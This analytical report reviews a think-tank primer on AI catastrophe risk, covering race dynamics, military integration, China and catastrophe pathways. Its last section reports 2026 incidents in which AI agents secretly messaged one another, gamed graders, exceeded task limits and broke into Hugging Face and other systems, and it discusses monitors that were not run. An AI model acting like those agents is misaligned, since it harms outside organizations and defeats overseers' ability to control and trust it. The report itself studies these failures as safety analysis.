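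Releasing a model's weights also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can inspect them, and an institution can keep using the exact version it has tested. ChatGPT users did not have that option in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model and made it more flattering.

Theft takes control away from the developer without bringing those benefits. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, lists 38 ways an attacker could obtain a model, including bribery and break-ins. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using Claude on Anthropic's own computers. If they had run a stolen or open model on their own computers, no developer could have noticed.

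A popular model, whether open or closed, also links otherwise unrelated systems. If five banks use five unrelated models, each of which misjudges a certain kind of event 1 percent of the time, the chance that all five misjudge the same event is one in ten billion. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in a hundred. Each bank could test its own system thoroughly without learning that the other four would fail at the same time.

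### How far had integration gone?

In its 2024 primer, CNAS described the integration of AI into high-risk domains as largely "still in its nascent forms", which left government and industry an opportunity to shape it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the best argument that this should remain true for a long time. The essay distinguishes inventing a method from adopting it, which depends on how fast organizations can change. It reports a review of about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason, since complex models are hard to check and regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration enforce caution.

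The essay's main example is a sepsis-prediction program made by Epic, a hospital software company. The program looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctors' own suspicions. The example gives hospitals a reason to adopt such programs slowly, but it doesn't show that they do, because they were already using this one when outsiders discovered how badly it worked. The essay also cites the flash crash as a case in which regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers, but these came after the crash.

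Some institutions behave as the essay predicts. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, found no improvement in detection and stopped using it. Companies have been less careful with AI agents. RAND cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already adopting AI claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Armed forces have moved much faster. Israel was using AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza by late 2023, so the primer's description was already doubtful for military systems when it appeared. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a program called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that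 had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time.

That speed is the purpose of the system, but it also couples sensor errors more tightly to strikes, because if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each has far less time to question a recommendation. No public evidence shows how often Maven is wrong or how often its operators catch the mistakes. Results from West Point cadets classifying pictures of aircraft are a poor substitute for that evidence.

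*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement by HFES, the main American society of human-factors researchers, condemned the "high-level push for untested, immature AI in defense operations". It urged Congress to bar AI from critical uses in defense, aviation, healthcare, power and transportation unless developers had tested how well people could understand and correct it. The society also criticized the government for canceling Anthropic's contracts and labeling it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models without constraints.

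AI integration is still least advanced in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls AI's role in national security across the nuclear-armed states "still-nascent". It adds that no existing model or simulation captures the whole of a nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are necessary but not enough. Officials who add AI to such a system therefore cannot test the combination fully before they have to rely on it.

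## Conditions of AI development and the claim about China

An institution's deadlines, budget, rivals and habits affect how carefully it tests an AI system before relying on it. The primer's fourth dimension covers these conditions, which influence how many faults developers leave in a system and how well a society copes when one does harm.

| Condition | How it raises the risk | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
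| Competitive pressure | Developers cut precautions to keep up with rival companies or countries | Failure becomes more likely |
| Deficient safety culture | Staff don't report problems, or managers don't act on them | Failure becomes more likely |
| Underinvestment in safety research | Methods for finding and fixing faults lag behind the systems | Failure becomes more likely |
| Engineering memory life cycles | The engineers who remember a failure retire, and their successors take more risks | Failure becomes more likely |
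| Weak social resilience | People and institutions cannot absorb a shock or recover from it | Damage grows |

The division is not exact, since a company whose staff hide bad news will probably have more failures and will also be slower to warn others about them.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about competition into a small mathematical model. They wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. Several teams race to build the first true AI, which the model assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score wins:

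Score = c − s

The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because the team gets its own success in place of a rival's. But the team also runs the extra risk in the races it would have won anyway, which is one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance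 when

s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

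| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when µ is higher, meaning that skill counts for more and cutting corners gains less. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*. A leader only 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2.

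The model has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several companies are close to the frontier, and an accident at one of them would not end the competition. The model also assumes that every precaution costs speed, but some precautions improve the product, such as those that keep a coding agent from deleting a customer's files. In one respect the model is too optimistic, because every team in it bears the full harm of a disaster, while a real company's losses stop at bankruptcy, however much damage it has done to other people.

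### The Pentagon's strategy and the problem of agreeing on limits

The US military has adopted the language of a race as policy. On January 9, 2026, the secretary of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo does not define "alignment", which may refer to what AI systems have learned to pursue or to agreement among the department's offices. The surrounding passage is about the speed of adoption and fits either reading.

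The department wants to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and it makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo includes testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It orders monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, along with measures of the systems' use and contribution to missions, but no count of errors or near misses.

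AI companies could in principle agree to slow down together, for example by setting capability limits that no company could pass without showing adequate safeguards. They would first need a common measure of capability, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model plans or uses tools, and a company could make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning without improving its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity would therefore encourage the kind of training that made later versions of o3 more likely to choose what their grader would reward.

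In the race model, an agreement like this could move every team away from the equilibrium, but only if each team could check that the others were keeping to it. A measure that companies can game is therefore a serious flaw.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Competition may also change what people are willing to call safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that talk of an AI arms race is leading the United States to discard standards that came out of the nuclear arms race. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

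Their example of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. Starr held that engineers should estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and that society, through its representatives, should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Engineers can check a design against such a limit and reject it if it fails.

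AI has no agreed number of this kind. In Khlaaf and West's account, companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap by doing both jobs themselves. They have also borrowed terms from safety engineering and loosened their meanings, including "safety case", which traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Fear of China then becomes a reason to field systems that would fail the older tests. Khlaaf and West think this could backfire, because adversaries could exploit unreliable models in American weapons and infrastructure.

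Their account makes the history somewhat tidier than it was. Starr's best-known paper on acceptable risk appeared in 1969, twenty years after the first Soviet bomb test, so the nuclear race had long been under way before engineers had such thresholds to apply. The point about separating the two jobs does not depend on the dates.

People who favor faster adoption answer that delay is dangerous too. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has emphasized that the department historically used too little AI and now needs to adopt it rapidly. Drexel makes a broader case in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), arguing that the race is already under way, that China is unlikely to cooperate substantially, and that near-equal capabilities would push both countries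 to lower their standards. Drexel concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can.

The race model partly supports Drexel, since a leader with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions without falling behind. But the leader has to use the lead for that purpose, and the Pentagon, in its memo, tells officials to use it to move faster.

Some advocates of the race profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements and white papers. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Their financial interest is a reason to want evidence from others, though it does not make them wrong about China.

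The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced a survey of national-security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to maintain American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

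The arguments for speed do not address Khlaaf and West's main objection, which is about who sets the limit on errors and whether such a limit exists. The Pentagon could adopt AI quickly and still publish the error rate above which it will not field a targeting system.

### Money, habits and memory

Companies may spend too little on safety research because of competition, and also because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected damage, only $5 million of which would fall on the company. If the company paid for it, society would gain $40 million but the company would lose $5 million. If the company publishes the results, its rivals get them free. Governments can correct this by funding the research or by making companies liable for the full damage.

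The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, published up to November 2023, which found a large and growing field. But safety's share of research could still shrink if the rest of AI research grows faster. There is no agreed figure for safety's share of research or spending, and any figure would depend heavily on definitions. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, is both safety work and product development, so two companies doing the same work could report very different safety budgets.

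A safety culture is the set of habits that determine whether people report problems and managers act on them. The National Interest (2026) criticized OpenAI's culture after the company's models broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI's report presented the incident as useful information for defenders and included no pledge to prevent another. Yet people had relaxed the models' safety limits for the test, designed the environment they escaped, and given them the tool that let them reach the internet.

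That is a fair account of the causes. However, a company that publishes an embarrassing report also lets others learn from it, and if it gets only blame, the next company may keep quiet. American aviation has long dealt with this by giving pilots who promptly report their own mistakes some protection from penalties.

Henry Petroski, an American engineer, argued from the history of structures such as bridges that even a profession that learns from a failure may later forget it. As You On AI's *The Complacency Cycle* summarizes his argument, engineers respond to a collapse by revising their codes and designing with generous margins. Then the people who saw the collapse retire. Their successors know the revised rules but don't remember the disaster that prompted them, and each time a new bridge stays up, they become convinced that they can trim the margins a little more.

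Petroski's examples include the collapses of the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State in 1940. The gaps are 28 and 33 years, close to the length of a career. A few famous collapses can't establish a regular cycle, because other bridges fell in between, but the mechanism is plausible.

AI engineers have very little of this kind of memory because their profession has not had a catastrophe, and a lesson about one model can seem out of date when its successor appears a few months later. Written records of near misses therefore matter more in AI than they did in bridge building.

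The public may remember an accident for decades. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) cites a statistical analysis that linked Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants. Rising costs and other changes may account for part of these declines. Still, one company's accident could plausibly set back the whole AI industry. All AI companies therefore have an interest in safety, but each also has a reason to hope that the others will pay for it.

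### Accidents that began in the contract

The conditions under which a system is developed can lead to an accident many years later. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces three American military accidents to how the armed forces bought their software. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that both normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organizations begin their analysis too late, once a system is already in use. One study of military aviation mishaps attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the stage when engineers were still working out the concept.

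Ding mostly blames the "waterfall" method, in which the military writes its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and its future operators test it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

The Aegis system aboard the *Vincennes* came out of this process. It gave the crew correct altitude readings for Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued fiercely in the 1970s for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, sailors had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. The official report on the shootdown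 has 153 pages and refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times, but never mentions RCA.

Ding finds a similar history behind the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Pilots were already afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to them. Two days after the loss of the British Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Counting that incident, three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war involved friendly aircraft.

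In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. In backup mode, the ship's navigation system let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and they became confused about who controlled which propeller. The system also used touch screens instead of mechanical throttles. The Navy had modernized the system without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. When it surveyed its crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

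Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, which involved 2,627 flights. The Air Force planned the flights with software that Kessel Run, its own development group, had built in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the group made several repairs within 12 hours.

A single successful operation is weak evidence, as Ding acknowledges. The accidents are also weaker evidence against the waterfall method than they might seem, because if most military software of the period came from waterfall contracts, most software accidents would involve such contracts even if the method were harmless. The details of the accidents are more persuasive, especially the warnings that managers ignored or received too late to act on.

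The Pentagon's 2026 strategy follows part of Ding's advice by calling for frequent updates and for feedback from operators within days. But Ding wants operators to take part while engineers can still change the design. A department that buys a finished commercial model and fields it within 30 days has little influence over how the company trained it.

### Limiting the damage

Social resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Under the primer's definition, it can determine whether an accident becomes a catastrophe. If a failure has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. Halving either the chance or the cost would cut that by $1 billion. An advantage of spending on resilience is that it often helps whatever the cause of the shock, as spare hospital beds do in both natural and engineered outbreaks.

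Lawfare argued in July 2026 that the American government should prepare before AI capabilities jump again. It recommended hiring more technical staff, building resilience against new kinds of misuse, and standardizing how officials evaluate open models. It warned that unprepared policymakers might have to choose between a crackdown and accepting a dangerous model's place in society.

A country can also build resilience without foreign developers' cooperation, which matters to the primer's argument because Drexel and Withers expected much of the danger to come from abroad.

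### The case against China

The CNAS primer calls "the outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. It attributes this likelihood to the Communist Party's efforts to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents.

Drexel and Hannah Kelley, a CNAS research assistant, had already made this argument in the Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). Their main analogy is Chernobyl. People in the Cold War worried mostly about nuclear weapons, but the era's worst nuclear catastrophe happened at a power plant in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. A flawed reactor and a series of operator errors caused it, and a secretive government then mishandled the crisis. Drexel and Kelley think that today's attention to an AI arms race could likewise distract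 people from the risk of an accident in an authoritarian state.

On acceleration, Drexel and Kelley point to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. They compare it with earlier campaigns, above all the Great Leap Forward. That campaign, Mao Zedong's drive to industrialize, led to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people. They argue that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the leader. Public opinion may not restrain the government much, since nearly four in five Chinese respondents in a 2022 Ipsos survey thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

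The evidence on crisis management comes largely from epidemics. China's government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, and the disease eventually infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. China then spent $850 million on public-health systems meant to prevent a repeat. Yet when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the government did not acknowledge that it spread between people until January 20, and by then seven million people had left the city.

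Drexel and Kelley argue that censorship produces "disaster amnesia", in which the public cannot demand reforms after accidents it never hears about, and businesses do not learn from them. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. This resembles Petroski's cycle, except that censorship can cause forgetting before anyone retires. A chapter in *The Life of the Party* (Chiu, Kardon and Kelly, 2025) makes a related argument, that the party's need for a flattering history weakens its ability to learn from its mistakes.

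### Does the claim hold up?

Of the three premises, acceleration makes an accident more likely, mismanagement makes it worse, and censorship does both, because it prevents learning beforehand and delays warnings afterward. Under the primer's definition, mismanagement can also turn a disaster into a catastrophe. Suppose that over some period American developers have ten serious accidents and Chinese developers have five. If one in ten of the American accidents and three in ten of the Chinese ones become catastrophes, the expected numbers of catastrophes are 1 and 1.5, which makes China the more likely source despite having half as many accidents. Nobody knows the real values, so the same evidence about Chinese laboratories is compatible with the claim being right or wrong.

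Acceleration no longer distinguishes China very well, since the Pentagon's strategy puts speed ahead of caution at least as openly as anything Drexel and Kelley quote from Beijing. The race model only partly supports their point about challengers. In that model, a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, but the strongest team still wins and so causes any disaster. Outside the model, a laggard can cause one too. China also has plenty of competition at home. It has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), although most of them are presumably far from the frontier.

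The record on epidemics is the strongest part of the case, because early warning matters a great deal when harm can spread. It would matter for an engineered virus or a self-spreading cyberattack, but much less for a market crash that is over in minutes. Drexel and Kelley chose their examples from among China's failures. A fair test would also need crises that China handled well and failures by democracies, such as the response to Hurricane Katrina.

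China has taken the danger more seriously since the primer appeared. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risks from advanced AI and the need for international coordination became more concrete. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the same risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. According to Thorbecke, the government warns in a new version of its AI safety framework that AI development may become self-accelerating.

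In 2023 Drexel and Kelley argued that much of China's AI legislation exists to keep companies obedient, help them compete and suppress information that threatens the regime. In 2025 Drexel still considered China's safety culture deficient despite its regulations, and rated it a greater danger than the state of diplomacy or of cooperation within the industry. A framework document cannot settle whether he is right, because it shows what officials worry about and not what engineers do. But it does suggest that the government sees risks in the technology as well as benefits.

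The first of the 2026 agent incidents to become public, according to CNAS, was the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic then disclosed incidents that went back to April. These incidents do not necessarily contradict the primer, because American companies had the most capable models and it is not surprising that such failures appeared there first.

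AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities in one case that year. The News International's *China’s AI agents are showing the same risks as US models* (2026) reports that Chinese systems showed behavior resembling a breakout in other tests. Tests like these show that Chinese models can misbehave in ways similar to US models, but not how often Chinese companies have had serious incidents of their own.

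In a country that censors news of accidents, a lack of reports means little. Suppose that ten serious incidents had taken place in Chinese laboratories. If each had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 0.1 percent, so silence would be strong evidence that they had not happened. If censorship reduced each incident's chance to 5 percent, the chance of hearing about none would be about 60 percent, and silence would be weak evidence either way.

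A lack of reports is not evidence of hidden accidents, though, so anyone who dismisses that lack has to base the claim about China on the three premises alone. American disclosure is also incomplete, since companies can report only what they notice, and OpenAI was apparently slow to notice the Hugging Face intrusion. In a later column, *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* (2026), Thorbecke asks AI companies to put more effort into discovering, tracking and disclosing what their agents do.

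The origin of an AI catastrophe is also becoming harder to identify. CNAS (2026) describes Chinese systems with open weights that anyone can download, and holds that the most significant risks come from the political system behind them. But if a company in Texas downloaded such a model, removed its safeguards, connected it to a power grid and caused an accident, the model would be Chinese, but the operator would be American and the American government would be in charge of the response. Chinese censorship would have little effect on how that crisis went. Open weights also let foreign researchers test the models themselves, which censors in Beijing cannot easily prevent.

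The evidence supports a narrower claim than the primer's. If a fast-spreading accident began in China, the government's habits would probably make it worse and delay the warning to other countries. The evidence does not show that such an accident is more likely to begin there than in the United States.

An essay from Tsinghua CISS, an international-security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that countries now compete over how AI risk is defined. Chinese observers therefore have reason to suspect that a Washington think tank's claim that the main danger lies in China is part of that competition. Thorbecke proposes direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information. They should probably be careful about what they share, because in the race model, knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Reports of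 accidents and of the fixes that worked would be safer to exchange than news of progress.

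## How the four dimensions combine on the way to a catastrophe

Although the primer presents its 22 issues one at a time, CNAS holds that they are most likely to lead to catastrophe in combination. Its summary does not explain how they would combine. It names three possible catastrophes, each of which would require different failures in a different order: AI-accelerated production of biological weapons, a financial meltdown from AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons through AI-enabled command systems.

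### A biological attack

The biological scenario starts with someone who wants to kill many people but lacks some of the necessary skill. A developer releases a model that can supply it, which is a failure in the new capabilities dimension. Competition may have shortened the model's testing, which falls under the conditions of development. Then either the model's safeguards fail, or the attacker downloads an open model and removes them. For a catastrophe to follow, the attacker must still make and spread the pathogen, and health authorities must fail to contain the outbreak.

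Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a similar sequence as a flowchart. A developer releases a biological design tool, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. Early in the sequence, developers can limit what the tool can do. Later, governments can make a pandemic less likely or less severe. Some of the best ways to stop an attack have little to do with AI. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and the police can find the attacker.

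Chin uses the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others, as a historical comparison. The sender had expert knowledge and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment, yet the attack fell far short of a catastrophe. An AI model could replace part of that knowledge but not the equipment.

Each step in this scenario depends on the one before, so blocking any of them stops the attack. The primer's third dimension, the integration of AI into complex systems, contributes least because the attack doesn't require a hospital, bank or army to install the model.

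### A financial meltdown

The financial scenario begins with integration into a complex system and doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Chin points out that the 2010 flash crash, which briefly erased almost $1 trillion in market value, took minutes, but the move to automated trading that made it possible took years. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm. It concludes that automated markets have both tight coupling and complex interactions, the combination that Perrow thought would make accidents normal.

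A market crash could start with an event unlike anything in the trading models' training data. If many firms' models misjudge the event in the same way, which is a failure of robustness, they all sell at once. The models don't need to be very capable, since simple programs were enough in the 2010 flash crash.

A sudden fall in prices can reverse quickly, as in the 2010 flash crash, when most of the loss disappeared within half an hour. To cause a lasting meltdown, the fall has to hurt firms that owe money. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion in shares and borrowed $9 billion to buy them. A 10 percent fall wipes out the fund's own money. It then has to sell shares to repay its lenders, which pushes prices down further and may ruin other funds. If the lenders also run short, companies that never traded a share can no longer borrow to pay their staff.

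Regulators could limit borrowing in advance and test how different firms' models behave together. Once a crash begins, exchanges can halt trading, and if the crash spreads to lenders, the central bank can lend to them. A brief halt can interrupt a feedback loop between trading programs, but it doesn't help a fund that cannot pay its debts.

Early measures are hard to get because nobody has lost money yet. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, predicted that AI would cause a financial crisis if regulators did not act soon. A year later, Frazier (2024) found in *Selling Spirals* that the warning had gone largely unheeded.

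### An accidental exchange of weapons

The military scenario begins with the conditions of development, as rival governments add AI to their warning and command systems before they understand how it will behave there. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that the United States had no guidance to limit the future use of AI in nuclear command. It added that nobody had tested the expected benefits, such as greater stability, against less risky ways of achieving them.

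The system then fails technically by reporting an attack that is not happening, with more confidence than the report deserves. The operators must then believe the report. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode people's control over AI systems in this way. Finally, the leaders either fire or put their forces on alert, and the other side may see the alert as preparation to attack.

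An operator stopped such a sequence in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. AI could make such judgments easier or harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) lists improved confidence in warnings as an opportunity from AI and other new technologies, and new pathways to nuclear escalation as a risk. Much will depend on whether the officer has evidence from outside the warning system.

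CNAS (2025) recommended technical and policy criteria for when and how to keep people in the loop, along with crisis-management arrangements with China and Russia. A direct line between governments is a particularly useful last defense because it can help regardless of what caused the false alarm. But it has to work within minutes, whereas officials have years to decide whether to install the AI.

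### When public information fails as well

CNAS also warns in the primer that AI can spread false information in a crisis. This could make all three scenarios worse. False medical advice could spread during an outbreak, false reports of a bank failure could start a run on the bank, and a fake video could seem to show a leader ordering an attack. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists manipulating information with synthetic media alongside weapons proliferation and new risks of military escalation.

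A small change in public trust can decide whether an outbreak of the same disease shrinks or grows. Suppose each infected person would normally infect two others, but people who follow instructions to isolate infect nobody. If 60 percent comply, each case leads to 0.8 new cases on average. If false messages reduce compliance to 40 percent, each case leads to 1.2. After ten rounds of infection, 1,000 cases per round would fall to about 107 at 60 percent compliance but rise to about 6,200 at 40 percent.

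None of the 22 issues covers this directly, though it overlaps with social resilience. It also doesn't always come last in the sequence, since a false report can start a bank run as well as worsen one.

### Why conditions can matter most

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe requires one failure from each dimension: a reckless race between developers, a dangerous capability, a technical fault and a badly integrated system. If each has a 10 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is

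0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a race, when it happens, raises the chance of each of the other three to 30 percent:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0027, or 27 in 10,000

The joint chance is 27 times higher because conditions affect three other failures at once, tripling the chance of each. Tripling the chance of a technical fault alone would only have tripled the joint chance.

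Someone who looked at each failure separately could miss this. If the other three each have a chance of about 7.8 percent without a race and 30 percent with one, each still has an overall chance of 10 percent. An official who multiplied the accurate overall figures for all four failures would get a combined chance of 1 in 10,000, which is 27 times too low. If the race has already begun, its own 10 percent no longer applies, and the combined chance is 2.7 percent.

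The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that a race affects everything else. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this assumption, since its teams take fewer precautions when they compete harder. Other shared causes would have a similar effect. For example, a single popular model could bring the same dangerous capability and the same fault into thousands of institutions at once. The calculation therefore shows that shared causes matter, and conditions of development are only the most likely of them.

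### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, in incidents that combined failures from several dimensions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, during training, agents that the company had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and some reached the internet. One of the company's teams noticed signs of both late that month.

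On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the service. The leaders of the response did not realize that agents had been using the service to communicate, and cybersecurity tests resumed after the repair. By July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again and had regained internet access. Between July 10 and 12 they broke into Hugging Face.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. By July 19 they had gained administrator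 access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

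Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began the review. OpenAI locked away the model that had done most of the damage and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On August 26, it published a 37-page technical report. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the disclosures as part of a wider debate about AI and security that had already prompted the White House to intervene.

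| Dimension | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | The models could find unknown security flaws and combine them | The models needed only basic, well-known methods |
| Technical failures | The models cheated on a test and ignored the limits of their task | The models dismissed evidence that their targets were real |
| Integration | Separate agents shared discoveries and took up one another's goals | A test run with an outside partner had an internet connection that neither company knew about |
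| Conditions | Early warnings did not reach the people who needed them | Neither company had checked the test records thoroughly enough |

The table fits OpenAI's incident well. The agents were attempting 898 security tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but many carried on for days because they wrongly reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. This was specification gaming. The messages let agents stuck on different tasks pool their work.

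OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, but it suggests that monitoring alone could have interrupted the sequence. The company already had such monitors but was not running them on these tests. It had also left out the safeguards included in its customers' versions, and later found that the usual ChatGPT setup made the models over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

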